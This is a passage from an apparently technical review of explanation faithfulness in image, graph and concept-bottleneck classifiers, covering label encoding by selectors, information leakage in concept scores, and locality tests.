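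Both designs lose accuracy. On ImageNet, Jeanneret and colleagues report 74.4% for a B-cos transformer and 75.0% for their Hindered Transformer, compared with 81.1% for a standard transformer of the same size. Without pooling, the Hindered Transformer reached 71.5%, although its explanations were more precise. Tomczyk and colleagues found that a B-cos transformer averaged 83.2% over eleven datasets, almost ten points below their isolated-part model, which used a transformer of similar size.

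Zhang, Nejdl and Tang (2026), in *SAP-ViT*, keep full self-attention and build a patch sum on top of it for medical images. The logit of class c is

ℓ_c = b_c + Σ αᵢ(W_c · eᵢ),

where eᵢ is the final token of patch i, W_c and b_c belong to a linear classifier, and the weights αᵢ sum to 1. A penalty encourages the model to concentrate the weight on a few patches. The sum is exact, but every token has already passed through all the attention layers, so both αᵢ and eᵢ can carry evidence from the whole image. The table compares these designs with BagNet, which averages isolated patch scores.

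| Model | Terms before weighting | Do other regions affect the term? | Do other regions affect the weight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | Patch scores | No | No |
| Self-explaining network for images | Learned concepts | Yes | Yes |
| B-cos network | Pixel values | No | Yes |
| Hindered Transformer | Patch features | Only through pooling | Yes |
| SAP-ViT | Final patch tokens | Yes | Yes |

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and train a second model to trace influential tokens back to the input. The second model compares a patch's token before and after the transformer, estimates the context the token has gained, and searches for input patches that resemble this context. However, one term in its loss falls as the estimated context becomes more similar to the token's own input patch. If training fully minimized that term, every token's best match would be its own patch, wherever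 its evidence came from. The second model also uses only αᵢ to select which tokens to trace, so its map is the same for every class.

The resulting maps highlight regions that matter. Zhang and colleagues inserted and deleted regions in order of importance and measured the gap between the insertion and deletion scores, where a larger gap is better. Across four datasets, SAP-ViT averaged 0.216, and the next best method, LIME, averaged 0.143. LIME explained a standard transformer, so the comparison mixes differences between models with differences between explanations. On pneumonia X-rays, LIME scored 0.248 and SAP-ViT scored 0.130. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a sparse model is poorly suited to evidence spread across the lungs. The test doesn't measure how much of a token's evidence came from other patches.

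### Selectors that pass on the answer

Select-then-predict models use two networks. A selector takes the whole input and picks a few words or pixels, and a predictor classifies from those alone. The choice of pixels can itself carry information, so the selection may not be a safe explanation even though the predictor receives nothing else.

Suppose the task is to tell odd digits from even ones in images with black borders. The selector recognises the digit, then reveals a pixel on the left edge if it is odd and one on the right edge if it is even. Both pixels are always black, so the predictor learns to use only their position, and it scores 100%. A simple removal test would not expose this, because hiding the selected pixel also hides its position. The position of one pixel in a 28 × 28 image can encode 9.6 bits (784 possible positions), while identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3.

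Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that training produces such codes. They used L2X, an existing method that trains both networks together, and let its selector reveal only one pixel per image. The predictor identified the digits with 96.0% accuracy.

They also proved that this is optimal under common conditions. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalises each selected feature, then the best solution selects at most one feature. Showing the predictor enough of the digit to recognise would take more pixels and incur a larger penalty. The penalty is meant to keep explanations short, but it therefore favours encoding the label in the selection. When the label is uncertain, different selections can encode different probabilities.

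A second theorem concerns features that only determine which other features matter. Troponin, for example, is a blood marker of heart injury. In patients with chest pain, a heart scan may best predict survival when troponin is abnormal, while a chest X-ray may be more useful when it is normal. A selector can read the troponin value and reveal only the scan or only the X-ray. The predictor can infer the troponin result from which one it receives, so troponin never appears in the explanation, although it matters for every patient.

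Jethani and colleagues propose EVAL-X, an evaluator that learns to classify from randomly masked inputs. A coin toss decides whether to keep each feature, so the positions of the kept features carry no information about the label and the evaluator can learn only from their values. Given a black pixel on the left edge, the evaluator should give an odd digit a probability of about half. Retraining the predictor on the selected pixels would not reveal the problem, because the new predictor could learn the same code. A companion method, REAL-X, trains the selector with a predictor of this kind, which removes the reward for encoding.

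The method has a practical weakness when selections are very small. Random masks keep about 392 of 784 pixels, so the evaluator is almost never trained on only one or two. An ideal evaluator would be correct for every subset, but a real one has to extrapolate to these cases.

### What the unselected words reveal

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, had already described the same failure in text classifiers. A selector could pick the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. In their beer-review experiments, an earlier model by Lei and colleagues tended to select colour words such as "yellow" and "dark-brown". Most reviews of a beer's appearance begin with its colour, so the selector could use some colours to signal a good review and others a bad one. The model's accuracy was 76.4%, against 82.3% for a classifier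 that read the full text, so whatever code it had learned did not generalise well.

A selector that uses a code leaves the real evidence in the words it doesn't choose. Yu and colleagues detected this problem by training an extra classifier on those words. The table shows the results on balanced sets of reviews about appearance, where guessing would score 50% and a classifier given the full text scored 87.1%. The introspective selector first predicts the label, then uses that prediction to choose words.

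| Selector | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from the remaining words |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Lei and colleagues' model | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Introspective | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Introspective, with an opponent | 85.3% | 73.6% |

Accuracy alone would have favored the introspective selector, which nearly matched the full text, even though its explanations were worse. It left behind more evidence than random selection did. On longer reviews with human annotations, 68% of the words it highlighted were in the right passages, compared with 86% for Lei and colleagues' model.

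The remedy in the last row adds the classifier of unselected words to training as an opponent. If L_p is the predictor's loss and L_c the opponent's, the selector pays

max(L_p − L_c + h, 0),

where h is a margin. It avoids this cost only if the selected words are more informative than the rest by at least h. On the annotated reviews, this raised the share of correctly placed highlights from 68% to 86%, while accuracy fell by about one point.

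The opponent forces the selector to include real evidence, but the selector can still encode the label in what else it selects. For example, it could choose all the informative words and add a comma for positive reviews or a full stop for negative ones. Jethani and colleagues address this gap by training the predictor on random masks, which don't teach it to treat a selected comma as a sign of a positive review.

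### Sum-of-Parts and its 0.04

Sum-of-Parts (SOP) combines selection with an exact sum. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) first proves that models with one term per feature cannot reproduce the effects of adding and removing features when the target contains products, such as x₁x₂ + x₂x₃. One group of features per product is enough to reproduce these effects exactly.

SOP therefore learns groups for each image. One component takes the whole image as input and forms up to 20 groups, each containing a fifth of the patches. A frozen, pretrained classifier scores each group with the rest of the image masked. Another component compares the groups and assigns weights, many of them zero, and the prediction is the weighted sum of the scores. On a version of ImageNet, SOP misclassified 26.7% of images, compared with 50.1% for BagNet and 9.7% for the unrestricted classifier.

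Tomczyk and colleagues included SOP in their isolation audit, which measures how a part's evidence changes when other parts of the image are removed. On birds, removing other parts changed 1.7% of SOP's evidence, and 11.6% remained after the group's own pixels were removed. By these measures, SOP came close to full isolation. But the contributions SOP assigned to its groups had a rank correlation of only 0.04 with the effects of removing them, while the prototype models that leaked heavily scored at least 0.11. Removing SOP's groups in order of assigned importance was barely more effective than removing them at random.

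Tomczyk and colleagues report no cause for the low correlation. Selection may be the cause, though this is an inference from SOP's design. Suppose three groups score 5, 4 and 4 for a species and have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their contributions are 3, 1.2 and 0.4, for a total of 4.6. If someone removes the first group's pixels and the model moves its weight to the other two, the new score is 4. The first group's contribution was 3, but removing it lowered the score by only 0.6. The model may also form new groups from the altered image.

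This account fits the 1.7% figure only if the selection was held fixed in that measurement or the groups' scores were compared before weighting. Otherwise, the shifting weights would have changed the evidence there too. Overlap between groups could explain both results without that assumption. Twenty groups that each contain a fifth of the picture cover it four times over, so removing one group damages others, while keeping only one group leaves its pixels intact. Repeating the removals with the groups and weights frozen would help to separate the explanations. If the correlation stayed near zero, changes in selection could not be the main cause.

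A hidden code like the one in the digit example is less likely. You et al. trained a network to predict the class from the shapes of SOP's groups alone, and its accuracy was 0.10%, no better than chance. With groups from one gradient-based method, accuracy was 13.40%. SOP's classifier is also frozen, so it can't learn a code together with the selector. But the shape test used ImageNet classes instead of birds and left out the groups' weights. A component with access to every group's features could still give more weight to the groups that support a particular class.

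SOP did much better in You and colleagues' own removal tests, which inserted and deleted the most important regions step by step. It had the best scores of 15 methods on ImageNet. Those tests measure how well a method finds regions that matter to the prediction, whereas the audit's correlation measures how well each group's number predicts the effect of removing that group.

### Explanations of graphs

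Graph neural networks classify structures such as molecules, treating atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. In each layer, every node updates its vector with information from its neighbours, so after a few layers a node's vector also describes its surroundings. Self-explainable versions output a subgraph along with the prediction, for instance the group of atoms that supposedly makes a molecule toxic.

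Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, tested three such designs on four datasets and concluded that it is hard to call them faithful by design. They compared each explanation with a random subgraph of the same size. In one artificial dataset, the class depends only on whether a graph contains a five-node ring or a house shape. One model classified every graph in it correctly, but deleting the model's explanation made the answer wrong in only 1% of cases, compared with 50% for deleting a random subgraph.

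Some good scores were also no better than the random baseline. On a dataset of molecules that may cause mutations, another model had a perfect unfaithfulness score of 0.00, but so did random subgraphs. Results varied by task, and the model that failed on rings and houses beat the baseline on a dataset about which compounds enter the brain. Christiansen and colleagues suggest that prototype-based explanations may be faithful to the prototypes but lose that faithfulness when the model translates them into nodes and edges.

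Even a correct minimal explanation can fail a faithfulness test. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that, on some tasks, the smallest subgraph sufficient for the prediction has zero faithfulness. For example, if one harmful group is enough to make a molecule toxic and a molecule contains two, either group is sufficient for the prediction. Neither is necessary, because the molecule is still toxic when one is removed. The faithfulness score combines sufficiency and necessity, and is zero if either is zero. An explanation that covers every cause would have to include both groups.

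*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) examines a simpler check, which feeds a model its own explanation and compares the new explanation with the old one. Existing models often produce a different explanation the second time, but on datasets with human-annotated explanations the differences are mainly in unimportant edges. The selector for odd and even digits would probably fail a check like this, because it can't recognise a digit from a single black pixel. Training for consistency could hide this problem, however, since the selector could learn to reselect whichever pixel it receives.

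## Extra information in the scores of concept bottleneck models

Self-explaining networks for images learn their own concepts, and people have to guess afterwards what each one means. A concept bottleneck model uses concepts that people have named in advance and labelled in the training data. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for deep networks. The concept stage is a network g that gives each concept a score, ĉ = g(x), and the label stage is a network f that sees only these scores, ŷ = f(ĉ). If f is linear, the logit of a class is

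w₁ĉ₁ + w₂ĉ₂ + … + wₖĉₖ + b,

and the contribution of a concept is its score times a fixed weight.

Information can reach the prediction only through the scores, but a score can still contain more than its concept. According to *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on these models, the design assumes that, given the true concepts c, the input contains no further information about the label y. If the concepts leave out information about y, it is either lost at the bottleneck or leaks through it.

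### Three ways to train the two stages

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays on a four-step scale, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other was to identify bird species in the CUB dataset, using 112 attributes such as wing colour.

Independent training fits g to the concept labels and f on the true concepts, and connects the two networks only at test time. Sequential training fits g first, then fits f on g's scores. Joint training fits both at once by minimizing the task loss plus λ times the concept loss, and it approaches sequential training as λ grows.

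| Training | Knee error (scale of 0 to 3) | Birds misclassified | Bird concepts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | – |

On bird photographs, joint training recovered about four of the 6.5 points of task accuracy that independent training had lost, but the number of wrong concepts per photograph fell only from about 3.8 to 3.5 out of 112. Slightly better concept predictions may explain some of the gain, and extra information in the scores may explain the rest. Koh and colleagues picked the λ with the highest task accuracy among those that kept concept accuracy high, and that rule does not limit how much extra information the scores can carry.

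The effect of a given λ depends on the number of concepts and the kind of loss. The researchers chose 0.01 for the bird task, where the loss adds up 112 concepts. The same value was far too weak for the knee task, which has ten concepts and a different kind of loss. At that setting, replacing the knee model's predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased its error.

### A full bit inside a correct answer

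Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the label for someone who knows the true concepts, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once that person also sees the scores.

Suppose a concept is present in every image, and its score is 0.91 when y = 0 and 0.97 when y = 1. If both labels are equally common, knowing that the concept is present leaves one bit of uncertainty about y. The score removes all of that uncertainty, so the leakage is one bit. Concept accuracy is still 100%, because both scores round to "yes", which removes the difference that reveals y.

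A finer measure called AUC, the chance that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it, has a similar weakness. AUC is perfect whenever every image with the concept scores higher than every image without it, however much the scores vary among the images with the concept.

The code barely affects the concept loss either. The standard loss for a concept that is present is −ln(score), which gives 0.094 and 0.030 here, or 0.0624 on average. A constant score of 0.94 would give 0.0619. Encoding the label therefore adds only about 0.0005 to the concept loss, while the task loss can fall from 0.693, the loss of a coin toss, to almost nothing. Even compared with a score of 1 on every image, the code gives a lower joint loss for any λ below about 11. With scores of 0.99 and 0.999, the limit rises to about 125. Scores still closer to 1 raise it further, so in principle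 leakage can lower the joint loss at any finite λ, provided that f can amplify ever smaller differences.

Suppose the label's logit is 100ĉ − 94. It is −3 for one label and +3 for the other, so the model is right every time. A user who sees that the concept is present and correctly sets its score to 1 gets a logit of 6 on every image, and accuracy drops to 50%.

Makonnen and colleagues estimate leakage in a real model by training one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the concepts and the scores together. Their estimate is the difference between the two classifiers' average losses. An imperfect classifier's average loss is higher than the entropy it is used to estimate, so the difference can be too high or too low. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for true leakage. On artificial data with planted leakage, the estimates mostly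 fell as the planted amount fell, and boosted decision trees gave the steadiest results.

The definition cannot detect leakage when the true concepts determine the label, because H(y | c) is then zero and so is the leakage, whatever the scores contain. This is the case in the bird experiments, where Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same concept labels by majority vote. Parisini and colleagues found that a classifier trained on such labels identifies the species perfectly. By this definition, no bird model with the full set of concepts can leak, even if its score for wing colour also encodes the beak.

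### Leakage without joint training

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) trained models with a single concept at a time. The joint model made far fewer errors than a classifier that received the concept's true value, so its score must have carried extra information. Independent and sequential models did about as well as was possible from the true value alone. The paper attributed this to the fact that nothing in their training rewarded learning about the label before the concept layer.

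Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that concept scores can carry extra information even without an incentive to do so. They used images of handwritten digits, half odd and half even, with no fours or fives. Their two concepts were "is 4" and "is 5". Both are false for every image, so the expected accuracy of predicting parity from the true concepts is 50%. They trained the concept network first and froze it, then trained a second network to predict parity from its two scores, which it did with 69% accuracy.

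A soft score reflects how far an input lies from the concept's decision surface, the boundary between "yes" and "no". Suppose the concept is "taller than 180 cm" and the label is "taller than 165 cm". The concept's score is a smooth curve that passes through 0.5 at 180 cm, 0.12 at 170 cm and 0.018 at 160 cm. For everyone under 180 cm the true concept is "no", which doesn't determine the label. But the score exceeds 0.047 exactly when the person is taller than 165 cm, so the second stage can recover the label just by using that threshold instead of 0.5. The score contains this information even though the concept network was trained without the label, because the network had to use height to predict the concept.

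In the digit experiment, the scores for "is 4" and "is 5" had correlations of −0.72 and −0.67 with the direction along which the images vary most. That direction alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy. The network had no examples of fours or fives from which to learn a boundary, so the variation in its scores presumably reflects how it happened to respond to the other digits.

A second experiment shows the geometry more clearly, using data with two features and three concepts, exactly one of which is true at each point. The true concepts predict the label with 74.5% accuracy, and the features predict it with 99.3%. A sequentially trained model reached 95.9% from its concept scores. Because the concepts exclude one another, the three scores lie on a plane, and this plane was a mildly distorted copy of the original two features. When Mahinpei and colleagues restricted the scores to the range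 from 0 to 1, the distortion grew and accuracy fell to 89.5%. The result depends on a technical choice about the output layer, so high task accuracy is poor evidence that the concepts are relevant.

They also replaced meaningful concepts with random ones, each defined by which side of a random boundary an image's pixels fall on. The task was again parity, this time with the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7.

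| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from true yes-or-no values | Accuracy from soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network that saw the pixels reached 99%, so 100 meaningless scores let most of the useful information through.

By the definition above, the middle column shows no leakage, because the true concepts carry the information, though some researchers have concluded from it that hard concepts leak too. Hard predictions can still leak information through their errors. If a detector wrongly reports a hooked beak mainly on photographs of gulls, the error is evidence of a gull. Parisini and colleagues nevertheless treat hard models as free of leakage by construction. In their version, f learns only from true concepts, so it never learns to use such errors.

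*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) still describes sequential training as a way to mitigate leakage. This is partly right, because sequential training doesn't reward the concept network for encoding extra information in the difference between scores such as 0.91 and 0.97. But the second stage can still use any extra information the scores happen to contain. How much this improves accuracy varies with the task. In Koh and colleagues' bird experiments, sequential training was no more accurate than independent training.

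### A missing concept

Joint training can gain much more when the concepts are incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues drew three independent numbers, x, y and z, and gave the model seven nonlinear functions of them as input. The concepts were whether each number is positive, and the label was whether at least two are positive. They then removed the concept for z.

Given the true values of the other two concepts, the label is certain when they agree, and either label is equally likely when they differ. The best possible accuracy is therefore 75%, and the best AUC is 0.875, which a classifier trained on the true values achieved. A jointly trained model with the same two concepts reached an AUC of 0.999. At λ = 0.1, each of its scores predicted its own concept with an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98. But the model had also spread information about the missing concept, whether z was positive, across both scores,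 and each predicted it with an AUC of about 0.75, where chance is 0.5.

An obvious remedy is to add a third, unlabelled score that can encode the missing concept, z. Mahinpei and colleagues concluded that this does not solve the problem, because the new score's AUC for z averaged 0.4 over repeated runs, with a spread of 0.4. But this average is hard to interpret. Without labels, the score can encode z in either direction, and a perfect but reversed code has an AUC of 0. A mixture of codes in both directions would average about 0.5.

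The other two scores also contained less information about z. Their AUC for z fell from about 0.75 to 0.69 or less, close to the 0.64 and 0.66 in a model with all three concepts. The extra score therefore probably captured much of the information about z, at least in some runs. The named scores still contained some information beyond their own concepts, and in some runs the extra score also picked up information about x and y.

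Another remedy, concept whitening, makes a layer's dimensions uncorrelated and aligns some of them with concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues applied it to the digits 1 to 6, with the task of recognising those below 4. They aligned two dimensions with "is 1" and "is 2" and left "is 3" out. The result passed the method's own purity checks, but a small network given any single dimension could detect each of the three digits with over 95% accuracy.

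The checks had missed this because they reduce each dimension to one number, and a dimension in this layer is a whole map of activations. Uncorrelated dimensions can also remain dependent, as x and |x| do in an additive model. In this experiment the final layer averages each map before weighting it, so it could not use everything the small network found. Its weights were still misleading, at 0.874 for the dimension aligned with "is 1" and 0.056 for the one aligned with "is 2", although the two digits matter equally to the task.

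### Measuring leakage concept by concept

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage separately for each concept, which avoids the blind spot in the bird data. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

The measure compares the information about the label in the predicted score with that in the true concept, and dividing by H(y) keeps it between 0 and 1. In the example with 0.91 and 0.97, it is 1, the maximum.

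Suppose instead that the label is "at least one of two concepts is present", and that the concepts are independent and each present half the time. The concepts together determine the label, so I(y; ĉ | c) is zero for any model. The first concept alone provides 38% of the information about the label, so if its score reveals the label completely, CTL₁ is 0.62. When Parisini and colleagues trained models on a label of this form with λ = 0.01, the scores of the first concept were distributed more like the label than like the concept.

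The interconcept leakage score does the same for pairs of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

It is positive when two predicted concepts are more informative about each other than the true concepts are. This can help the model, because the score for one concept can then make up for a mistake in another.

Both measures compare amounts of information, which limits what they can detect. If a model learns a concept badly, the concept's score loses some legitimate information about the label. An equal amount of leaked information can offset this loss and make CTL zero. A low value is most convincing when the model also predicts the concept well.

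The scores detect differences that accuracy misses. Parisini and colleagues picked three pairs of models trained on artificial data. The models in each pair had almost the same accuracy, but the one listed second had more leakage. The last column shows their intervention score, which is the accuracy of a label stage trained on the true concepts minus the accuracy of the model's own label stage when it receives the true concepts in place of all the predicted ones.

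| Data | Form of the scores, and λ | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of numbers | Probabilities, 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.000 |
| Table of numbers | Logits, 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 0.301 |
| Flat shapes | Logits, 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.000 |
| Flat shapes | Logits, 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 0.139 |
| 3D shapes | Probabilities, 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0.000 |
| 3D shapes | Probabilities, 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0.674 |

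The last model's concept and label accuracy were both perfect to three decimal places. When it received the true concepts as ones and zeros, its label accuracy fell to about 33%. Someone who checked only the usual metrics would have had no reason to prefer either of the two models for 3D shapes.

### Four causes

Parisini and colleagues used the two scores to find what makes leakage worse. The first cause is weak supervision of the concepts. Leakage fell as λ rose, as Makonnen and colleagues also saw in a preliminary experiment. But leakage levelled off above zero, which fits the arithmetic of scores such as 0.99 and 0.999. Training became unreliable above a λ of about 10. Only three of five runs on the table of numbers reached 90% task accuracy, and leakage on 3D shapes rose again.

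A second cause of leakage is a type of score that can carry more information than the concept needs. Models that pass on logits kept more leakage than models that pass on probabilities, even at their best λ. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by 0.009, but their logits, 4.6 and 6.9, differ by 2.3. A second stage that receives logits can use this difference with weights of ordinary size.

The third cause of leakage is an incomplete set of concepts. Parisini and colleagues removed concepts from five datasets and trained models at three values of λ. Leakage increased in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Strong supervision did not generally prevent it, and models with high λ also lost accuracy.

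The fourth cause is a label stage that is too simple for the task. Suppose the label is yes when exactly one of two concepts is present, and the model answers yes if the two scores add up to more than 1.2. No linear rule can get all four cases right from the true concept values. With the scores below, the model gets all four right, and each score still rounds to the true value of its concept.

| Concepts present | Scores | Total | Model's answer | Answer with true concepts |
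|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 | No | No |
| First only | 0.99, 0.40 | 1.39 | Yes | No (total 1) |
| Second only | 0.40, 0.99 | 1.39 | Yes | No (total 1) |
| Both | 0.55, 0.55 | 1.10 | No | Yes (total 2) |

The concept stage computes the nonlinear part of the task and encodes the result in the decimals of its scores. If the four cases are equally common and a user enters the true concepts, accuracy falls from 100% to 25%. A linear stage trained on the true concepts would get 75%, so the intervention score is 0.5.

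Designers who build a model as a sum of parts choose a linear label stage so that people can read each concept's contribution. But if the task does not fit a sum of the concepts, the same restriction creates an incentive in training to change what the terms mean.

Parisini and colleagues found more leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons after they added nonlinear terms to the label. The evidence from one of their three datasets, a table of numbers, is less clear. Under their published formula, the new label is true when the third concept and at least one of the other two are true. A linear rule with weights of 1, 1 and 2 and a threshold of 2.5 can compute this exactly. But they report an accuracy of only 68.7% for a linear stage trained on the true concepts, so either the training failed to find such a rule or the published formula differs from the one they used.

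### When correct values make predictions worse

The practical promise of a concept bottleneck is that a person can correct it. Koh and colleagues showed that such corrections can work well. On the knee X-rays, entering the true values of just two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

To test whether leakage undermines such corrections, Parisini and colleagues trained models with many values of λ on eight datasets, six artificial and two real. The correlation between concepts-task leakage and the intervention score ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. It was 0.72 for birds and 0.49 for skin lesions, where leakage accounts for about a quarter of the variation. An older measure, which uses small networks to predict each concept from the scores of the others, correlated less strongly with the intervention score on every dataset, and its correlation for skin lesions was −0.06.

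When a model passes logits to its label stage, interventions may work poorly because a user who wants to enter "yes" has to pick a number. For these models, Parisini and colleagues therefore go too far in treating poor performance under intervention as certain evidence of leakage. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of each concept's training logits for "yes", and suspected that this choice partly explained their poor results. When they passed probabilities to the label stage instead, interventions worked better, although the share of misclassified birds rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They also found that corrections helped less with a linear label stage than with a small network, even under independent training, and could not explain why.

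Some failures may therefore come from giving f unfamiliar numbers rather than from overwriting hidden information. The two models of 3D shapes provide the cleanest evidence that leakage matters, because both use probabilities and they differ only in λ.

A good intervention score does not rule out leakage either, as Parisini and colleagues acknowledge. In the example with 0.91 and 0.97, correcting the concept lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%. But 50% is the highest accuracy the true concept allows, so a model that leaks as much as possible has an intervention score of zero.

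### Concept embedding models

Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced concept embedding models in 2022 to regain the accuracy that bottlenecks lose. For every input and every concept, the model produces two vectors, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent", as well as a probability ĉ. It passes on the mixture

ĉ × c⁺ + (1 − ĉ) × c⁻.

A user intervenes by setting ĉ to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. The concept loss applies only to the probability, so training barely limits what else the vectors contain.

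Suppose that for one photograph, c⁺ = (1, 7), c⁻ = (−1, 7) and ĉ = 0.9. The mixture is then (0.8, 7). The first number depends on the concept, while the second can encode the species. If a user corrects ĉ to 0, the vector becomes (−1, 7). The correction changes only the first number, so the model can respond well to corrections while still leaking information through the second.

Parisini and colleagues could not apply their leakage scores to these vectors, because the bias in estimates of information depends on the number of dimensions. They instead measured how informative the vectors were about the label and compared models with one another. Task accuracy rose with this information and showed no relationship to concept accuracy. They also cite an earlier result on birds, in which removing up to 90% of the concepts left task accuracy essentially unchanged. A user who reads the remaining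 concepts as the reasons for a prediction would see only a small part of what the model uses.

In ordinary bottleneck models, stronger supervision reduces interconcept leakage up to a point. In concept embedding models, a higher λ made each vector more informative about both its own concept and the others. The measure has no reference value to subtract, so some of the added information about other concepts could reflect correlations between the true concepts. The leakage scores of the probabilities fell at the same time, so anyone who checked only the probabilities would have concluded that the model was improving.

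Training these models also includes interventions, which replace some of the probabilities with the true values at random. Parisini and colleagues found that this can produce another form of leakage. Because the network takes the image as input, it can often predict which of the two vectors the true value will select, and it can put more information about the label into that vector. They call this alignment leakage and found it on two of five datasets, the table of numbers and the birds. When a user enters the correct value, the label stage then receives the vector with more information about the label, so accuracy improves for a reason that has little to do with the concept.

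*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* confirms that a model can leak information and still respond well to corrections. On a version of the bird task with only 22 concepts, concept embedding models responded to corrections at least about as well as an independently trained model with very little leakage. The correlations that Parisini and colleagues report therefore apply to models that pass on a single number per concept, where a correction overwrites both the concept's value and any extra information it carries.

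## Concept predictors that read the wrong part of the image

A concept score can be accurate, carry no extra information about the label, and still come from the wrong pixels. If the birds with red tails in a dataset are the same birds that have red heads, a red-tail detector can use only the pixels of the head and still match every red-tail label. Measures that compare a model's concept scores with the true concepts can't detect this, because the scores are correct.

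*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* reported an early sign of the problem in 2021. Its saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a score, covered the entire bird for "wing pattern" and missed the leg for "leg color". Both independent and joint training produced this result. But the paper acknowledged that saliency methods may be poorly suited to showing which parts of an image a predictor uses. Raman and colleagues instead changed the images and measured how the scores changed.

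### Three ways to change an image

A concept's local region is the smallest set of pixels from which a perfect observer could tell whether the concept is present. For tail color, the region is the tail. A predictor respects locality if its score depends only on that region, which is the isolation condition applied to concepts. Raman and colleagues devised three tests of locality.

Locality leakage measures the worst case. For an image x and a concept j, the test keeps the local region fixed and searches for changes elsewhere that maximise

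|g(x′)ⱼ − g(x)ⱼ|,

where g(x)ⱼ is the predicted probability of the concept and x′ is the altered image. A value of 0 means that no outside pixel matters, while 1 means that outside pixels can turn a certain "yes" into a certain "no".

Locality intervention replaces the image with another from the dataset in which concept j has the same value but other concepts differ, and measures how much the score changes.

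Locality masking hides part of the image. If a predictor respects locality, its output should change a lot when the mask covers the concept's own region and hardly at all when it covers another concept's region.

### Shapes that reveal nothing about one another

Raman and colleagues first used artificial images with one, two, four or eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square. The concepts specify the shape at each position. The shapes are independent, so a network can't learn a shortcut that predicts the shape at one position from the shape at another. Convolutional networks with three to seven layers all reached perfect concept accuracy within 50 passes through the training data.

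Locality leakage was at least 0.4 for every network and dataset, and above 0.9 for seven-layer networks on every dataset. The deeper networks also had more parameters and larger receptive fields, so Raman and colleagues held each of these constant in turn. Seven-layer networks still had a leakage of 1.0, which suggests that depth is the main factor. The effect of depth may be specific to convolutional networks. In fully connected networks, adding layers did not generally increase leakage, although widening one-layer networks raised it from 0.63 to 0.97.

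An existing measure of extra information in concept scores stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 at every depth on the two-shape images, so it did not reveal these differences.

Longer training increased leakage. Networks trained for 30 or more epochs had perfect concept accuracy but leakage of at least 0.9, and no training setting combined perfect accuracy with low leakage. Some of this increase may come from the network's growing confidence. Suppose a concept's logit is 1, and the worst outside change lowers it to −1. The probability falls from 0.73 to 0.27, so the leakage is 0.46. If further training multiplies every logit by five, the same change lowers the probability from 0.993 to 0.007, and the leakage is 0.99. The outside pixels have the same influence relative to the shape, but leakage has more than doubled. Raman and colleagues' results don't separate this effect from a real change in what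 the network reads.

The usual remedies did little to reduce leakage. Strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights) lowered it to 0.5 but reduced accuracy. Adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered images to the training data, left leakage between 0.6 and 0.9 and increased it in shallow networks.

Training on the final label can't be the only cause of leakage. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Obey Locality?* (2024), an earlier version of the study, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that leakage remained when they trained the concept predictors without the final task. Pruning the networks, which removes some of their weights, and then briefly retraining them did improve locality.

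### How much the worst case matters

The worst-case search finds images that no camera will produce. Raman and colleagues partly answered this objection by penalising large changes, and still found lightly altered images with a leakage near 1. But neural networks are sensitive to small, deliberately chosen changes, so although a leakage near 1 proves that isolation fails, it doesn't show that a network ordinarily reads the wrong shape.

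The results for natural changes are much better. Eight positions allow 256 combinations of shapes. When the training data contained half of the available combinations, swapping the other shapes moved a concept's score by only 0.06.

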